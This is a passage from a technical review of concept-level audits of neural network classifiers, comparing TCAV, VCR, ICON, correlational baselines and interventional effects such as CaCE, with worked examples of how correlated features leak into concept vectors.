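Penalising interventions that move a state away from natural ones with the same properties reduces the problem. In a synthetic task, this penalty cut the distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering the intervention's success rate. A hidden unit may still have switched on despite the smaller distance.

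Language models may partly correct unnatural activations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) created artificial activation vectors with the same averages and correlations as natural ones, then measured how much each vector's length grew as it passed through a layer. Natural vectors usually grew a little, while artificial ones often shrank. At the best layer, this measurement alone distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.965 to 0.997 in three models, so matching averages and correlations was not enough to make an activation natural.

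However, as the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, which would explain why language models still produce coherent text after fairly crude interventions. This error correction makes the objection less serious for large changes in behaviour, such as whether a model refuses a request. It is less reassuring for finer claims, because an activation can return to normal growth without regaining the meaning the researcher intended.

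The path of an intervention also matters when a model's natural activations lie along a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior (2026)* used questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving the activations in a straight line from one answer to another produced outputs far from the model's natural pattern, while moving them along a curve fitted to natural activations shifted the outputs smoothly through the neighbouring answers. *The Shape of Beliefs (2026)* reports a similar distortion in activations that represent a bell curve, where moving in a straight line to shift the bell curve's centre also made the bell curve too wide. A researcher who tried only straight lines might have attributed effects to the feature that came from the path.

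An X-ray with an unusual combination of features may well arrive from another hospital, so the model's response to it matters, but an altered internal state may never occur in deployment. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove under mild assumptions that adding a direction to a language model's activations almost surely produces a state that no prompt can produce. They conclude that making a model misbehave in this way does not show that a user could do the same with a prompt.

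The proof is weaker than it sounds because it concerns only exact matches. The possible prompts are limited in number and produce isolated points in a continuous space, so even a tiny random change to the model's state would almost surely miss all of them. A prompt that produces a state close to the altered one might still lead to the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts on three open models and found none, but they could not check every possible prompt.

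## How is a network's sensitivity to a concept measured?

Measuring sensitivity requires only a tiny change, so the activations stay close to their natural values. But no single pixel of a photograph corresponds to a concept like stripes or an ink marking, so an auditor has to find a direction in the network's activations that represents the concept before measuring the network's sensitivity to it.

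Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced a popular way to do this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The auditor collects images that show the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. The auditor runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier on those activations to separate the two sets. The concept vector, which many papers call a "concept activation vector" or CAV, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. In some cases, 30 pictures of a concept from a search engine were enough.

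Write $z$ for the activations that an image produces at that layer, and $g(z)$ for the score that the rest of the network computes from them for some class, such as "zebra". If $c$ is a concept vector of length 1, the network's sensitivity to the concept on that image is the directional derivative

$$\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g(z + \epsilon c) - g(z)}{\epsilon} = \nabla g(z) \cdot c.$$

For stripes, the derivative is how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move in the "striped" direction. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) scores a class by the share of its images for which this derivative is positive. Any set of images gives a vector, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the process 500 times with different random images and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. Adebayo and colleagues later tried TCAV on planted shortcuts.

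The researchers tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption printed on it. In one training set the caption always matched the picture, and in others it matched less often. They used accuracy on pictures without captions to measure how much each of four networks relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely matched this measure. But to fit the vectors for the captions, they randomly shuffled all the other pixels, which removed the correlation between the caption and the rest of the picture. An auditor with ordinary photographs can't easily do this.

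### Visual Concept Ranking

TCAV needs example images for every concept. Janizek and colleagues' Visual Concept Ranking (VCR) instead gets its labels from a vision-language model, as a MONET-style audit does. An auditor can therefore test thousands of concepts without guessing in advance which ones matter.

VCR first scores every image for every concept. If $\phi_v(I_i)$ is the vision-language model's vector for image $i$ and $\phi_t(C_k)$ is its vector for the name of concept $k$, the label is the cosine of the angle between them:

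$$Y_{i,k} = \frac{\phi_v(I_i) \cdot \phi_t(C_k)}{\|\phi_v(I_i)\|\,\|\phi_t(C_k)\|}.$$

The auditor then gives each image to the model under audit, with a prompt such as a question about whether a skin lesion is benign or malignant. For each image, VCR records one layer's activations at the last token of the prompt (a token is a word or part of a word). These activations form the rows of a matrix $Z$. For each concept, a ridge regression finds the weights that best predict the labels $y_k$ from the activations:

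$$\hat w_k = \arg\min_w \|Zw - y_k\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2.$$

VCR uses a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights because an audit typically has hundreds of images but thousands of activations per image, so many different sets of weights would otherwise fit the labels perfectly. Dividing $\hat w_k$ by its length gives the concept vector $c_k$.

The third step measures sensitivity. The output is the log-probability of an answer, such as "malignant", averaged over the answer's $L$ tokens:

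$$S_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P\big(\text{malignant}^{(t)} \mid I_i\big).$$

The concept's score is the average directional derivative of this output over the $N$ audit images:

$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla S(z_i) \cdot c_k.$$

A positive score means that a small step along the concept vector makes the answer "malignant" more likely.

Finally, VCR repeats the whole process on bootstrap samples, which are random draws from the audit images with replacement. It then uses a t-test to check whether each concept's average score differs from zero. With 20,000 concepts and the usual threshold of 0.05, about 1,000 concepts would pass by chance. VCR therefore uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of concepts, lowering it to 0.0000025.

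The calculation took 60 to 90 seconds for 328 skin images and one layer on a single consumer graphics card. Going from 500 concepts to 20,000 added only 8 seconds, because most of the time goes on loading the model and running it forwards and backwards on each image, which the auditor has to do only once for all the concepts.

The significance test is weaker than its strict threshold suggests, because drawing more bootstrap samples from the same images can raise the t-statistic. Suppose a concept's scores across bootstrap samples average half a standard deviation above zero. Almost a third of the samples would then give a negative score, and the choice of images could easily produce an average that far above zero. The t-statistic would be 2.5 with 25 bootstrap samples, which is far from significant after the correction, but 10 with 400 samples, which is highly significant. The spread of the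 bootstrap scores is a better guide to their reliability.

A concept's name can also mislead. The images that most strongly activated "Purpura/Petechiae", a term for small bleeds under the skin, showed surgical ink. "Hair" responded to scalps, and "wiring", a leading concept for abnormal chest X-rays, responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Janizek and colleagues therefore treat VCR's output as a list of hypotheses and look at the images behind each one.

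### The vector depends on the audit data

The gradient in these formulas is a property of the model, but the auditor fits the concept vector to the audit data. If two features usually occur together in those data, the vector for one may partly represent the other, and the score will then include the model's sensitivity to both.

The following example is an illustration, not a result from the literature. As before, A and B have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$ in the audit data. Suppose the network represents them along two perpendicular directions of length 1, $u$ and $v$, so that its activations are

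$$z = A\,u + B\,v + \text{noise}.$$

The rest of the network is linear, with gradient $w_A u + w_B v$. Changing B alone moves the activations along $v$, so the correct sensitivity to B is $w_B$.

A simple way to fit a concept vector is to subtract the average activations without the concept from the average with it. When B is high, A is also higher by $r$ times as much, so this difference points along $v + r\,u$. The directional derivative is then

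$$(w_A u + w_B v) \cdot (v + r\,u) = w_B + r\,w_A.$$

This equals the covariance of B with the output, which is what a correlational audit measures. (Scaling the vector to length 1 changes the size of the result but not its sign.) This holds however the network arranges its features, as long as the rest of the network is linear. Janizek and colleagues mostly applied VCR to the last layer, and the computation after the last layer of a typical language model is close to linear. If the auditor took differences of means, using a gradient there would do little to keep the audit from measuring correlation instead of causal effect.

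Ridge regression does better because it fits the weights on all the activations together. Without noise or a penalty, the regression can read B perfectly along $v$, so using $u$ would not improve the prediction. With noise, A helps predict B. For example, if a laterality marker is hard to detect but opacities are obvious, a regression that predicts the marker will put some weight on opacities.

Let $s$ be the noise variance in each direction plus the penalty per image. Solving the regression gives a vector whose component along $u$, relative to its component along $v$, is

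$$\frac{s\,r}{1 + s - r^2}.$$

The table uses the earlier weights, $w_A = 1$ and $w_B = -0.3$, with each vector scaled so that its component along $v$ is 1.

| Noise plus penalty, $s$ | Component along $u$ when $r = 0.6$ | Measured sensitivity to B when $r = 0.6$ | Measured sensitivity to B when $r = -0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.22 | −0.47 |
| 0.64 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.81 |
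| 2 | 0.45 | +0.15 | −0.98 |
| 10 | 0.56 | +0.26 | −1.07 |
| Very large (same as the difference of means) | 0.60 | +0.30 | −1.10 |

When $r = 0.6$, the sign is wrong for any $s$ above 0.64. If the model ignored B, its measured sensitivity should be zero but would equal the component along $u$.

Small audits make this worse because, when there are fewer images than activations and the noise is spread evenly, the regression overfits the noise, which acts like an extra penalty. With 3,000 activations and 300 images, $s$ is about ten times the noise variance even when $\lambda$ is close to zero. If each feature has a variance of 1, a noise variance of about 0.06 in each direction would then be enough to reverse the sign. VCR still found the right sign in most of Janizek and colleagues' tests under distribution shift, so the leakage there was usually smaller than this.

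Errors in the labels can cause leakage too. A vision-language model may give an X-ray a higher score for "marker" partly because the lungs are cloudy. If its label for B equals $B + 0.3A$, even a noiseless regression with no penalty gives the direction $v + 0.3u$, and the measured sensitivity to B is zero.

Repeating the fit doesn't reveal any of this. Every bootstrap sample comes from the same audit images, so it has roughly the same correlation between features. TCAV's 500 runs change the random images but keep the same examples of the concept. If most of the "striped" images also show grass, every run compares stripes plus grass with random images.

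### Why TCAV magnifies a small leak

VCR averages the derivatives, so a small leak adds a small amount to the score. TCAV uses only their signs, so a tiny positive derivative raises the score as much as a large one.

Suppose the model in the example ignores B, and B's correlation with A is only 0.05. Along the difference-of-means vectors, the sensitivity is 1 for A and 0.05 for B. Because the rest of the network is linear, these sensitivities are the same on every image, so both concepts get a TCAV score of 1, the highest possible. If the correlation were −0.05, B's score would be 0, which would indicate that B lowers the output on every image.

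In a real network, the gradient varies from image to image, so scores often fall between 0 and 1. But TCAV still can't distinguish a weak, consistent effect from a strong one. A leak is likely to be consistent if the network responds to the other feature the same way on most images. Kim and colleagues mention using the size of the derivatives instead. An auditor who reports TCAV scores should at least report the average derivative as well.

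### Evidence from trained networks

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of leakage, which they call entanglement, in networks trained on synthetic images. Each image contained several objects with different shapes, colours and textures. In one dataset, every combination was equally likely, while in another, triangles were the only red objects.

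For the class "striped triangles", TCAV should give high scores only to stripes and triangles. It did so for the network trained on the first dataset, but it also gave red a high score for the second network. That network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it is unlikely to have used colour. Perfect accuracy makes a strong response to red less likely, but doesn't rule out a slight one. The concept vectors for red and triangle had also become more similar. This leakage between concepts did not require a difference between training and audit data.

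Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested what happens when the audit data differ from the training data. They trained a network to classify skin lesions after removing every training image with a visible microscope lens. They then added a lens artifact to some of the melanoma images in nine audit datasets, so that the artifact's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94 across the datasets.

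The researchers scored 18 concepts and converted each method's scores to shares of the total, so an equal share would be 5.6%. The lens's share should have been near zero. A linear probe, which measures how well a concept can be predicted from the activations, gave the lens up to 12%, and this share rose with the correlation. TCAV's scores for the lens stayed high and fluctuated, with both classifier-based and difference-of-means vectors. In a similar test with a timestamp that the network had never seen, the timestamp's share under classifier-based TCAV ranged from 0.5% to 11% across similar audit datasets.

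A network can respond to something it never saw in training, as the watermark experiment suggested, so the correct score may not be exactly zero. But the network stayed the same throughout, so the changes in its scores must have come from the audit data.

### Layers and positions

A concept vector is also specific to one layer, and the measured sensitivity can have opposite signs at different layers. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' networks, the shape "cross" had a positive influence on a class when measured at one layer and a negative influence when measured at the next. Classifiers could identify the shapes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, so poor detection doesn't explain the difference.

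They summarise such conflicts with a score that is 1 when all layers agree on the direction of a concept's influence and 0 when they split evenly. The score averaged 0.84 on the synthetic images and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But 23% of the scores on synthetic images and 14% of those on ImageNet were 0.5 or lower. An auditor who checks only one layer can't tell whether the other layers conflict with it in this way.

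Some disagreement between layers is unavoidable. Vectors at two layers have the same effect on every input only if adding the first vector at the earlier layer always produces the same change at the later one. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires the layers in between to be linear, apart from a component that repeats each time the first vector is added. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition.

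A concept vector can also depend on where the concept appears in the example images. When the researchers fitted a vector to images with stripes only on the left, its largest components corresponded to the left side of the image. For the class "striped triangles on the left", TCAV scores were high for stripes on the left but often not significant for stripes on the right. This dependence is useful for checking whether a network treats the two sides differently. But if an auditor's example images all have a laterality marker in the same corner, the vector may not represent a marker elsewhere. VCR has a related weakness, as it was poor at measuring position itself as a concept.

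Nicolson and colleagues also applied these checks to a melanoma classifier. When the comparison images were random, the vectors for medical concepts identified those concepts with only 50% to 65% accuracy. Comparing each concept with images that lacked it raised accuracy to 60% to 75%, but then concepts with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, often had the most similar vectors, probably because they shared the same comparison images. Plausible TCAV scores are not good evidence that the vectors are right. Many of the scores from these vectors agreed across layers and matched what doctors would expect, but the researchers still concluded that the scores were uninterpretable.

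The vectors were much more accurate for a ruler in the image, but the ruler appeared to raise the melanoma prediction when tested at one layer and lower it at another. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, checking whether the similarities between related concepts make sense, and plotting which parts of the image contribute to each vector.

### Correcting the direction

The simplest correction is to choose better examples. As when adjusting a correlation, an auditor can compare cloudy lungs only with cloudy lungs, so that opacities can't affect the marker's vector. Drawing all the examples from one class, such as patients with pneumonia, is easier because it needs no labels for opacities, but it removes only the part of the correlation between the marker and opacities that is due to the class.

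Researchers also disagree about how to fit the vector. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) argues against classifiers and regressions because the direction that best detects a concept may not be the direction the activations move when the concept changes. In the paper's two-dimensional example, the model ignores a concept, and using the difference of means as the vector correctly gives a sensitivity of zero. A classifier's vector is tilted to avoid unrelated noise, so the sensitivity it gives depends on the angle of the noise.

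They also added artifacts to images and recorded how the activations changed, which gave them the true direction. Difference-of-means vectors were closer to this direction than the classifiers' vectors at every convolutional layer they tested, although the classifiers were better at detecting the artifacts. *ConEx* (2026) still uses differences of means, citing their robustness. But Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work, and the difference of means fails on correlated features in the two-feature example. An auditor therefore has to weigh the risk that patterned noise distorts regression against the risk that correlated features distort the difference of means.

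Small samples can reverse a fitted direction. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) warns of this for a classifier fitted on 216 examples with 768 activations each. Its remedy is to compress the activations to 64 dimensions before fitting and to flip the vector if held-out accuracy is below 50%. The accuracy check wouldn't reveal leakage, because a vector that mixes markers with opacities can still detect markers well.

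Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, fit many concept vectors together, with a penalty for vectors that are not perpendicular. They tested this on a blond-hair classifier that relied on a planted timestamp. White boxes often appeared alongside the timestamp. Removing the timestamp vector fitted without the penalty from the activations helped a little on images with timestamps but considerably reduced accuracy on clean ones. Removing the vector fitted with the penalty worked well on both.

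In the two-feature example, the difference-of-means vectors are $u + r\,v$ for A and $v + r\,u$ for B. Rotating them apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular recovers $u$ and $v$ exactly. But if only B's vector rotates, it ends up along $v - r\,u$, and its measured sensitivity is −0.9 instead of −0.3. The method also assumes that the true directions are perpendicular. If the network represents related concepts, such as beards and moustaches, along similar directions, separating their vectors introduces an error.

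Regressing the activations on the labels for A and B together avoids this assumption. The coefficients are then $u$ and $v$, whatever the correlation and whether or not the directions are perpendicular. Like adjusting a correlation, this requires accurate labels for every relevant feature. The regression also can't include all of VCR's concepts at once, because 20,000 labels are far too many for a few hundred images.

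Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, also analyses the concepts jointly. It divides the variation in a layer's activations among the labelled concepts and the outcome, and measures how much is left unexplained. In simulations, raising the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6 multiplied a linear probe's scores for the irrelevant concepts by 8 to 12, but ICON's by at most 1.2. In the lens test, ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the lens.

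ICON also did well on a model that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed the model's output mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the model on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance.

However, when two concepts overlap, ICON assigns the shared part to the stronger one. This convention reduces false alarms, but it could hide a shortcut that correlates closely with the diagnosis in the audit data. ICON also measures how much a concept explains, not how the output would respond if the concept changed. Rane and colleagues describe it as observational and recommend testing its findings separately.

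*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) builds causal requirements into the fitting. One penalty discourages changes in the output when the representation of a concept absent from the image is edited, and another encourages the effects of different concepts to add up. This may give cleaner explanations of individual predictions, but training the effects of absent concepts towards zero could hide what would happen if an absent marker appeared, which auditors often want to know.

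The most direct way to find a concept's direction is to add the concept to an input, change nothing else, and take the difference between the two sets of activations. Pahde and colleagues used this method as their standard of comparison. If an auditor adds a marker to an X-ray, for example, the difference shows how the network represents that marker, regardless of what else it usually appears with. But an auditor who has both images can also compare the model's outputs on them, which gives the marker's effect without a concept vector.

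## What happened when both kinds of measure were tested under shift?

The algebra predicts that a correlational audit will get the sign of a feature's effect wrong if the correlation between features changes enough. It gives no firm prediction for a sensitivity score, because the score depends on how much the concept vector leaks. Janizek and colleagues tested both measures on synthetic images, which let them control what a model learned from. The audit set was balanced in their first experiment, and in the second it reversed a correlation found in the training set.

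### A balanced audit set

The images showed simple shapes on grey backgrounds, an idea borrowed from the synthetic dataset of Nicolson and colleagues. The features came in eight pairs: red and green, square and circle, one object and many, horizontal and vertical, empty and filled, striped and solid, left and right, and top and bottom. Each image could contain both features of a pair, one, or neither.

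For each pair, the team made training sets of 400 images, half labeled "positive" and half "negative". They set feature A's correlation with the label at five levels from −1 to +1, and gave feature B the opposite correlation. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B, an open model from 2023, to complete the phrase "This image is" with the right label. They did this on ten resampled copies of each training set, which produced 400 models with two features to score in each.

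To find the true effects, they ran each model on 200 new images, 50 for each combination of A and B. A feature's effect was the average probability of "positive" on images with the feature minus the average on images without it. A and B are independent in these images, so neither confounds the other's effect.

VCR's sensitivities had a correlation of 0.53 with the measured effects across all 800 scores, and above 0.6 within each of six pairs. Even a perfect sensitivity score would not match the effects exactly, because the two measure different things.

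VCR failed on the two position pairs, left/right and top/bottom, where its scores had no significant positive correlation with the effects. CLIP's labels are one possible cause, because CLIP may not register where an object is. Nicolson and colleagues' vectors did distinguish left from right, but in a different type of network and with examples chosen for their position. Refitting VCR's vectors with the exact labels from the image generator would show whether CLIP's labels caused the failure.

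The correlational baseline, which correlates CLIP's labels with the model's outputs, did slightly better than VCR. Janizek and colleagues expected this, because the baseline doesn't fit a concept vector from a few images and so is less noisy. The balanced audit set also helped the baseline by removing the confounding. The baseline and the measured effect are nearly the same calculation on the same 200 images, one with CLIP's labels and the other with exact ones. This experiment therefore could not have exposed the main weakness of a correlational audit.

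### A correlation that reverses

The second experiment used the six pairs that didn't concern position. A predicted the label perfectly throughout, while B's relationship with the label reversed between the 400 training images and the 200 audit images.

| Images | Share with A | Share with B |
|---|---|---|
| Training, positive | 100% | 10% |
| Training, negative | 0% | 90% |
| Audit, positive | 100% | 80% |
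| Audit, negative | 0% | 20% |

B's correlation with the label was −0.8 in training and about +0.6 in the audit. A model trained on these images should treat A as evidence for "positive" and B, if it uses B at all, as evidence against it. The team fine-tuned ten models for each pair and counted how often each method gave the expected sign.

| Method | A scored positive | B scored negative |
|---|---|---|
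| VCR | 98% | 92% |
| Correlation of CLIP labels with output | 100% | 18% |

Janizek and colleagues repeated both experiments with a smaller model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, and with fine-tuning applied to the fourth-from-last block of layers instead of the last. They report similar trends each time. VCR used activations from the last block in every run, so the repeats do not test whether the results hold when it uses activations from another block.

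The baseline's failure was almost inevitable, because an accurate model's output follows A in the audit images, where B usually accompanies A. In the linear formula, B's covariance with the output is $w_B + 0.6\,w_A$, which is negative only if B lowers the output by more than 0.6 times as much as A raises it.

VCR's result was harder to predict. If A had leaked into B's concept vector in proportion to their correlation, it would have raised B's score, in the same direction as the baseline's error. In most models, any such leak was too small to make the score positive.

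The 92% is less precise than it looks because the 60 models are not independent tests. They share one base model and six feature pairs, and the models within each pair share one set of audit images. The five or so failures could all come from a single pair.

Second, the team chose some of the concept names after seeing VCR's results. "Empty", "filled", "striped" and "solid" were not significant in the first experiment, so the team looked at the top-ranked concepts and used "loops", "spots", "bars" and "cube" instead. An auditor would also check the top-ranked concepts, but this choice favours VCR in a comparison. It can't explain the whole gap, though, because without those two pairs VCR would still have the expected sign for B in at least 35 of the remaining 40 models, and the baseline in at most 11.

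### Did the models respond to B?

The 92% is how often VCR gave B a negative score, the sign Janizek and colleagues expected from the training data. They describe it as the rate at which VCR identified B's "true effect", but they counted a negative score as a success whatever the individual model did.

A model could solve this task with A alone. According to the paper, a model should learn to ignore B or weight it negatively. If a model ignored B, the correct score for B would be zero, but the experiment would wrongly count a negative score as a success. Models sometimes ignore such a feature, as Goyal and colleagues' network did with the colour of the bars.

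A small logistic regression on A and B illustrates how likely the expected sign is. Each word is coded as +1 when present and −1 when absent, and both weights start at zero. The first step of gradient descent gives B a weight of −0.8 times A's. With more training, A's weight keeps growing, while B's levels off at about −1.1. Once the model assigns 95% probability to the right label even when B points to the wrong one, adding B lowers the probability of "positive" by about 4 percentage points, and adding A raises it by about 95.

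So a negative sign is a reasonable guess, but the effect may be tiny. The sign is also less certain for OpenFlamingo than for this regression, because a pretrained network doesn't start from zero and might, for example, already associate green with "positive".

Another possible explanation for VCR's success is that the features in each pair are opposites. Whenever the training data favoured a direction for A, they favoured the reverse for B. Flipping the sign of VCR's score for A would therefore have given B the expected sign in 98% of the shifted models, without examining B.

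VCR might do something similar by accident. CLIP compares a word with the whole image, so it may give "circle" a lower score when the image also contains a square. Suppose CLIP's label for B equals $B - 0.3A$, and the model ignores B and has a weight of 1 on A. If A and B have a correlation of 0.6, the covariance between the label and the output is 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3, so the baseline gives B a positive score. But in the earlier two-feature network, a noiseless regression would fit the concept vector $v - 0.3u$, and the sensitivity would be −0.3. VCR would then pass and the baseline would fail, as they mostly did in the experiment, even though the model doesn't respond to B.

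It is unknown whether CLIP's labels behave like this. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by training some models in which A and B both raise the output and others in which B is unrelated to the label.

The experiment does show that VCR's score doesn't simply follow the correlation between a concept and the output in the audit data. The two scores for B had opposite signs in at least 44 of the 60 models. This is good evidence against trusting an unadjusted correlation after a shift, but weaker evidence that VCR measured B's effect correctly.

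### A fairer opponent

The baseline is also simpler than MA-MONET, the method it stands in for, so the 18% does not estimate how often MA-MONET would succeed. MA-MONET looks for what distinguishes a model's mistakes. In this experiment, a model that relied on A would make few mistakes in the audit, leaving MA-MONET little to analyze. A model that relied heavily on B would fail mostly on positive images that contain B, and MA-MONET might correctly list B as a likely cause.

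A correlational audit that adjusted for A might also have done much better. The audit images include all four combinations of A and B: 80 have both features, 80 have neither, 20 have only A and 20 have only B. A regression on both features should therefore recover B's effect, at least if the labels are exact and the model is roughly linear.

CLIP's labels are not exact, which affects the adjusted audit. In the earlier linear model, B's correct score is −0.3. If the labels for A have a correlation of 0.8 with the truth and those for B are perfect, the regression gives B a score of about −0.02, and slightly worse labels for A would make it positive. So the adjusted audit could have come close to VCR or done little better than the plain correlation, depending on CLIP's accuracy. Running it would have taken almost no extra work, because the labels and outputs were already available.

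The setting is narrow too. The models have 3 or 4 billion parameters, the images contain a few plain shapes, and only the correlation between two features changes. A new hospital may also have different cameras, patients and diseases, any of which could change how a network represents a concept or how accurately a vision-language model labels it.

### Varying the shift

The experiment used only one audit correlation, +0.6, so it shows whether a method passed at that value but not how close it was to failing. It doesn't identify the correlation at which VCR would fail, which depends on noise and label errors.

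Rane and colleagues did vary the correlation in their lens test, where TCAV kept giving a high score to an artifact that the network had never seen. They required a score near zero for an artifact that the network had no reason to use, whereas Janizek and colleagues required only the right sign. This difference may explain why TCAV failed while VCR succeeded. A small leak is enough to move a score away from zero but may not change its sign, and TCAV magnifies small leaks.

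*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) tests concept directions in language models under several shifts. In its training data, the environment strongly predicts the label, so a direction could reach high accuracy by encoding only the environment. The test data weaken, remove or reverse that correlation while keeping the label equally common. The paper compares how well directions detect the concept and how well they work for interventions, using 20 matched random seeds per method. A similar design for attributions would show whether a score degrades gradually or fails suddenly as the correlation changes.

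### Checking scores against what each model does

Rane and colleagues also trained ten versions of the skin-lesion network, with the lens artifact on 0% to 90% of the melanoma images. To estimate how much each of the nine networks that had seen the artifact relied on it, they compared the network's accuracy on test images that had the same pattern of artifacts as its training images with its accuracy on images without any. The difference rose from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points. If the audit images stay the same, a good measure's attribution to the artifact should rise with this difference.

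With ICON, the paper's method for dividing the variation in a layer among concepts, the lens's share of the total at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. Between a clean network and one trained on 40% lenses, linear probes and TCAV showed only subtle and inconsistent differences. These results use each concept's share of the total. The raw scores of the linear probe and the difference-of-means version of TCAV did rise with the shortcut, but mostly between the networks trained on 0% and 10% lenses.

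In a separate simulation, the team could calculate each concept's true importance. They generated simple images from a known causal graph and measured what share of the variation in each layer came from intervening on each concept. Of the 100 concepts, 85 had no influence on the images, so their true importance was zero. The error score was half the sum of absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement.

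This comparison included partial $R^2$, the adjusted correlational measure missing from the VCR experiments. Partial $R^2$ is the extra variation a concept explains when it is added to a regression that already includes all the others. At the model's output, partial $R^2$ had an error of 0.14 and ICON had an error of 0.15. One layer earlier, ICON's error was 0.22, and partial $R^2$ had the next lowest, 0.39. Partial $R^2$ needed about 5,000 images at that layer to match ICON's accuracy.

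An auditor with good labels for the relevant concepts may therefore do well with an adjusted correlation on the outputs, which needs no access to the network's internals. But the simulation had exact labels and no shift between training and audit. A share of variation also doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the output.

### Classifiers with a known target

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of measure on more realistic images. They trained each classifier to detect one visible property of a skin lesion, such as its pigmentation or blood vessels, so a good audit should rank that property first. They tested an adjusted regression of the classifier's output on seven concept scores and colour, an audit that changed one concept at a time with an image generator, and TCAV.

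Their first attempt shows why a test can't safely assume that a model relies on the feature it was trained to detect. They trained a classifier to separate images with high and low scores for "blue-whitish veil", a hazy patch over a lesion. But the veil was rare, and only 41 of 33,126 images scored 0.5 or more. The two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil scores and by 1.22 in blood vessel scores. The generator-based audit found that the classifier responded much more to blood vessels and pigmentation than to the veil, so the audit failed the test. TCAV passed because its example images came from the same confounded labels.

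The researchers then built 16 new classifiers from pairs of images that matched on the other concepts. The regression and the generator-based audit ranked the right concept first for all 16, while TCAV met its own pass mark for 11. With the default settings of Captum, a popular software library, TCAV passed for none of the three classifiers tested.

Rahman and colleagues attribute part of TCAV's poor performance to the layers they used. In two of their three network types, only averaging and a linear step follow the last layer, so TCAV's score at that layer can only be 0 or 1. Unlike TCAV, VCR doesn't count signs, so these failures don't directly apply to it.

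The regression's perfect record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Rahman and colleagues point out that matching removes most of the correlation between the target and the other measured concepts, so these classifiers can't reveal the main weakness of a correlational method. The test was also easy to pass, because a method only had to rank a classifier's main feature first. That is like getting A right in the VCR experiment, where the plain correlation scored 100%. It is harder to give the right score to a weak or unused feature that accompanies a strong one.

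The team also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, so there was nothing real to learn. Still, 13% of the generator-based tests on these classifiers showed a significant positive response, and four of the 18 would have been identified as pigmentation detectors. A benchmark for VCR should include models trained on shuffled labels, because VCR's significance test is weak.

The two kinds of measure disagreed when Rahman and colleagues applied them to six ordinary melanoma classifiers. Blood vessels had the largest regression coefficient in all six. But in the generator-based audit, raising pigmentation from its lowest to its highest setting increased the melanoma score by 2.77 on average (in log odds), while doing the same for blood vessels increased it by only 0.29.

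Neither result can serve as ground truth for the other. The regression depends on how concepts occur together in the photographs, and the generator's blood-vessel setting also altered other concepts. A follow-up analysis suggests that those changes lowered the melanoma score and hid part of the classifiers' response to the vessels.

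## What is gained by editing the feature and rerunning the model?

Rahman and colleagues' image generator changed other concepts along with blood vessels, so the result for blood vessels was unclear. Changing one feature without changing others is the hard part, but if an auditor can do it and rerun the model, the difference in output is the interventional effect. The auditor doesn't need to fit a concept vector or adjust for other features, and the result is in units that people understand, such as percentage points of predicted pneumonia.

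Goyal and colleagues defined this effect for concepts in images. The Causal Concept Effect (CaCE) of a concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ is

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)],$$

where $I$ is an image and $g$ is the process that turns a set of concepts into an image. The result depends on $g$. "Adding a car" could mean pasting the same cut-out onto every photograph, or it could mean taking the photographs again with a car parked in the street, and a classifier may respond differently to the two. The definition also assumes that someone can change one concept and leave the rest alone, which is impossible for concepts that exclude each other.

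Repainting a bar is easy, so Goyal and colleagues could calculate CaCE exactly in their experiment with coloured bars. When 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green, the network still ignored colour, so colour's CaCE was zero. But colour's TCAV score was 1.0, the highest possible.

Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class distorted the TCAV score. A very weak response to colour could have the same result, because TCAV counts only the signs of the derivatives, while a CaCE that small would round to zero. Either way, the TCAV score was a poor measure of how much colour mattered. On another dataset, where the true effect of colour was 0.39, its TCAV score was 0.96, lower than the score for the colour that the network ignored.

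### Edits made by a generative model

Most concepts are harder to change than the colour of a bar. To find out whether a classifier of doctors depends on gender, an auditor would ideally replace each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and pose. Goyal and colleagues approximated such edits with a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the classifier's training data.

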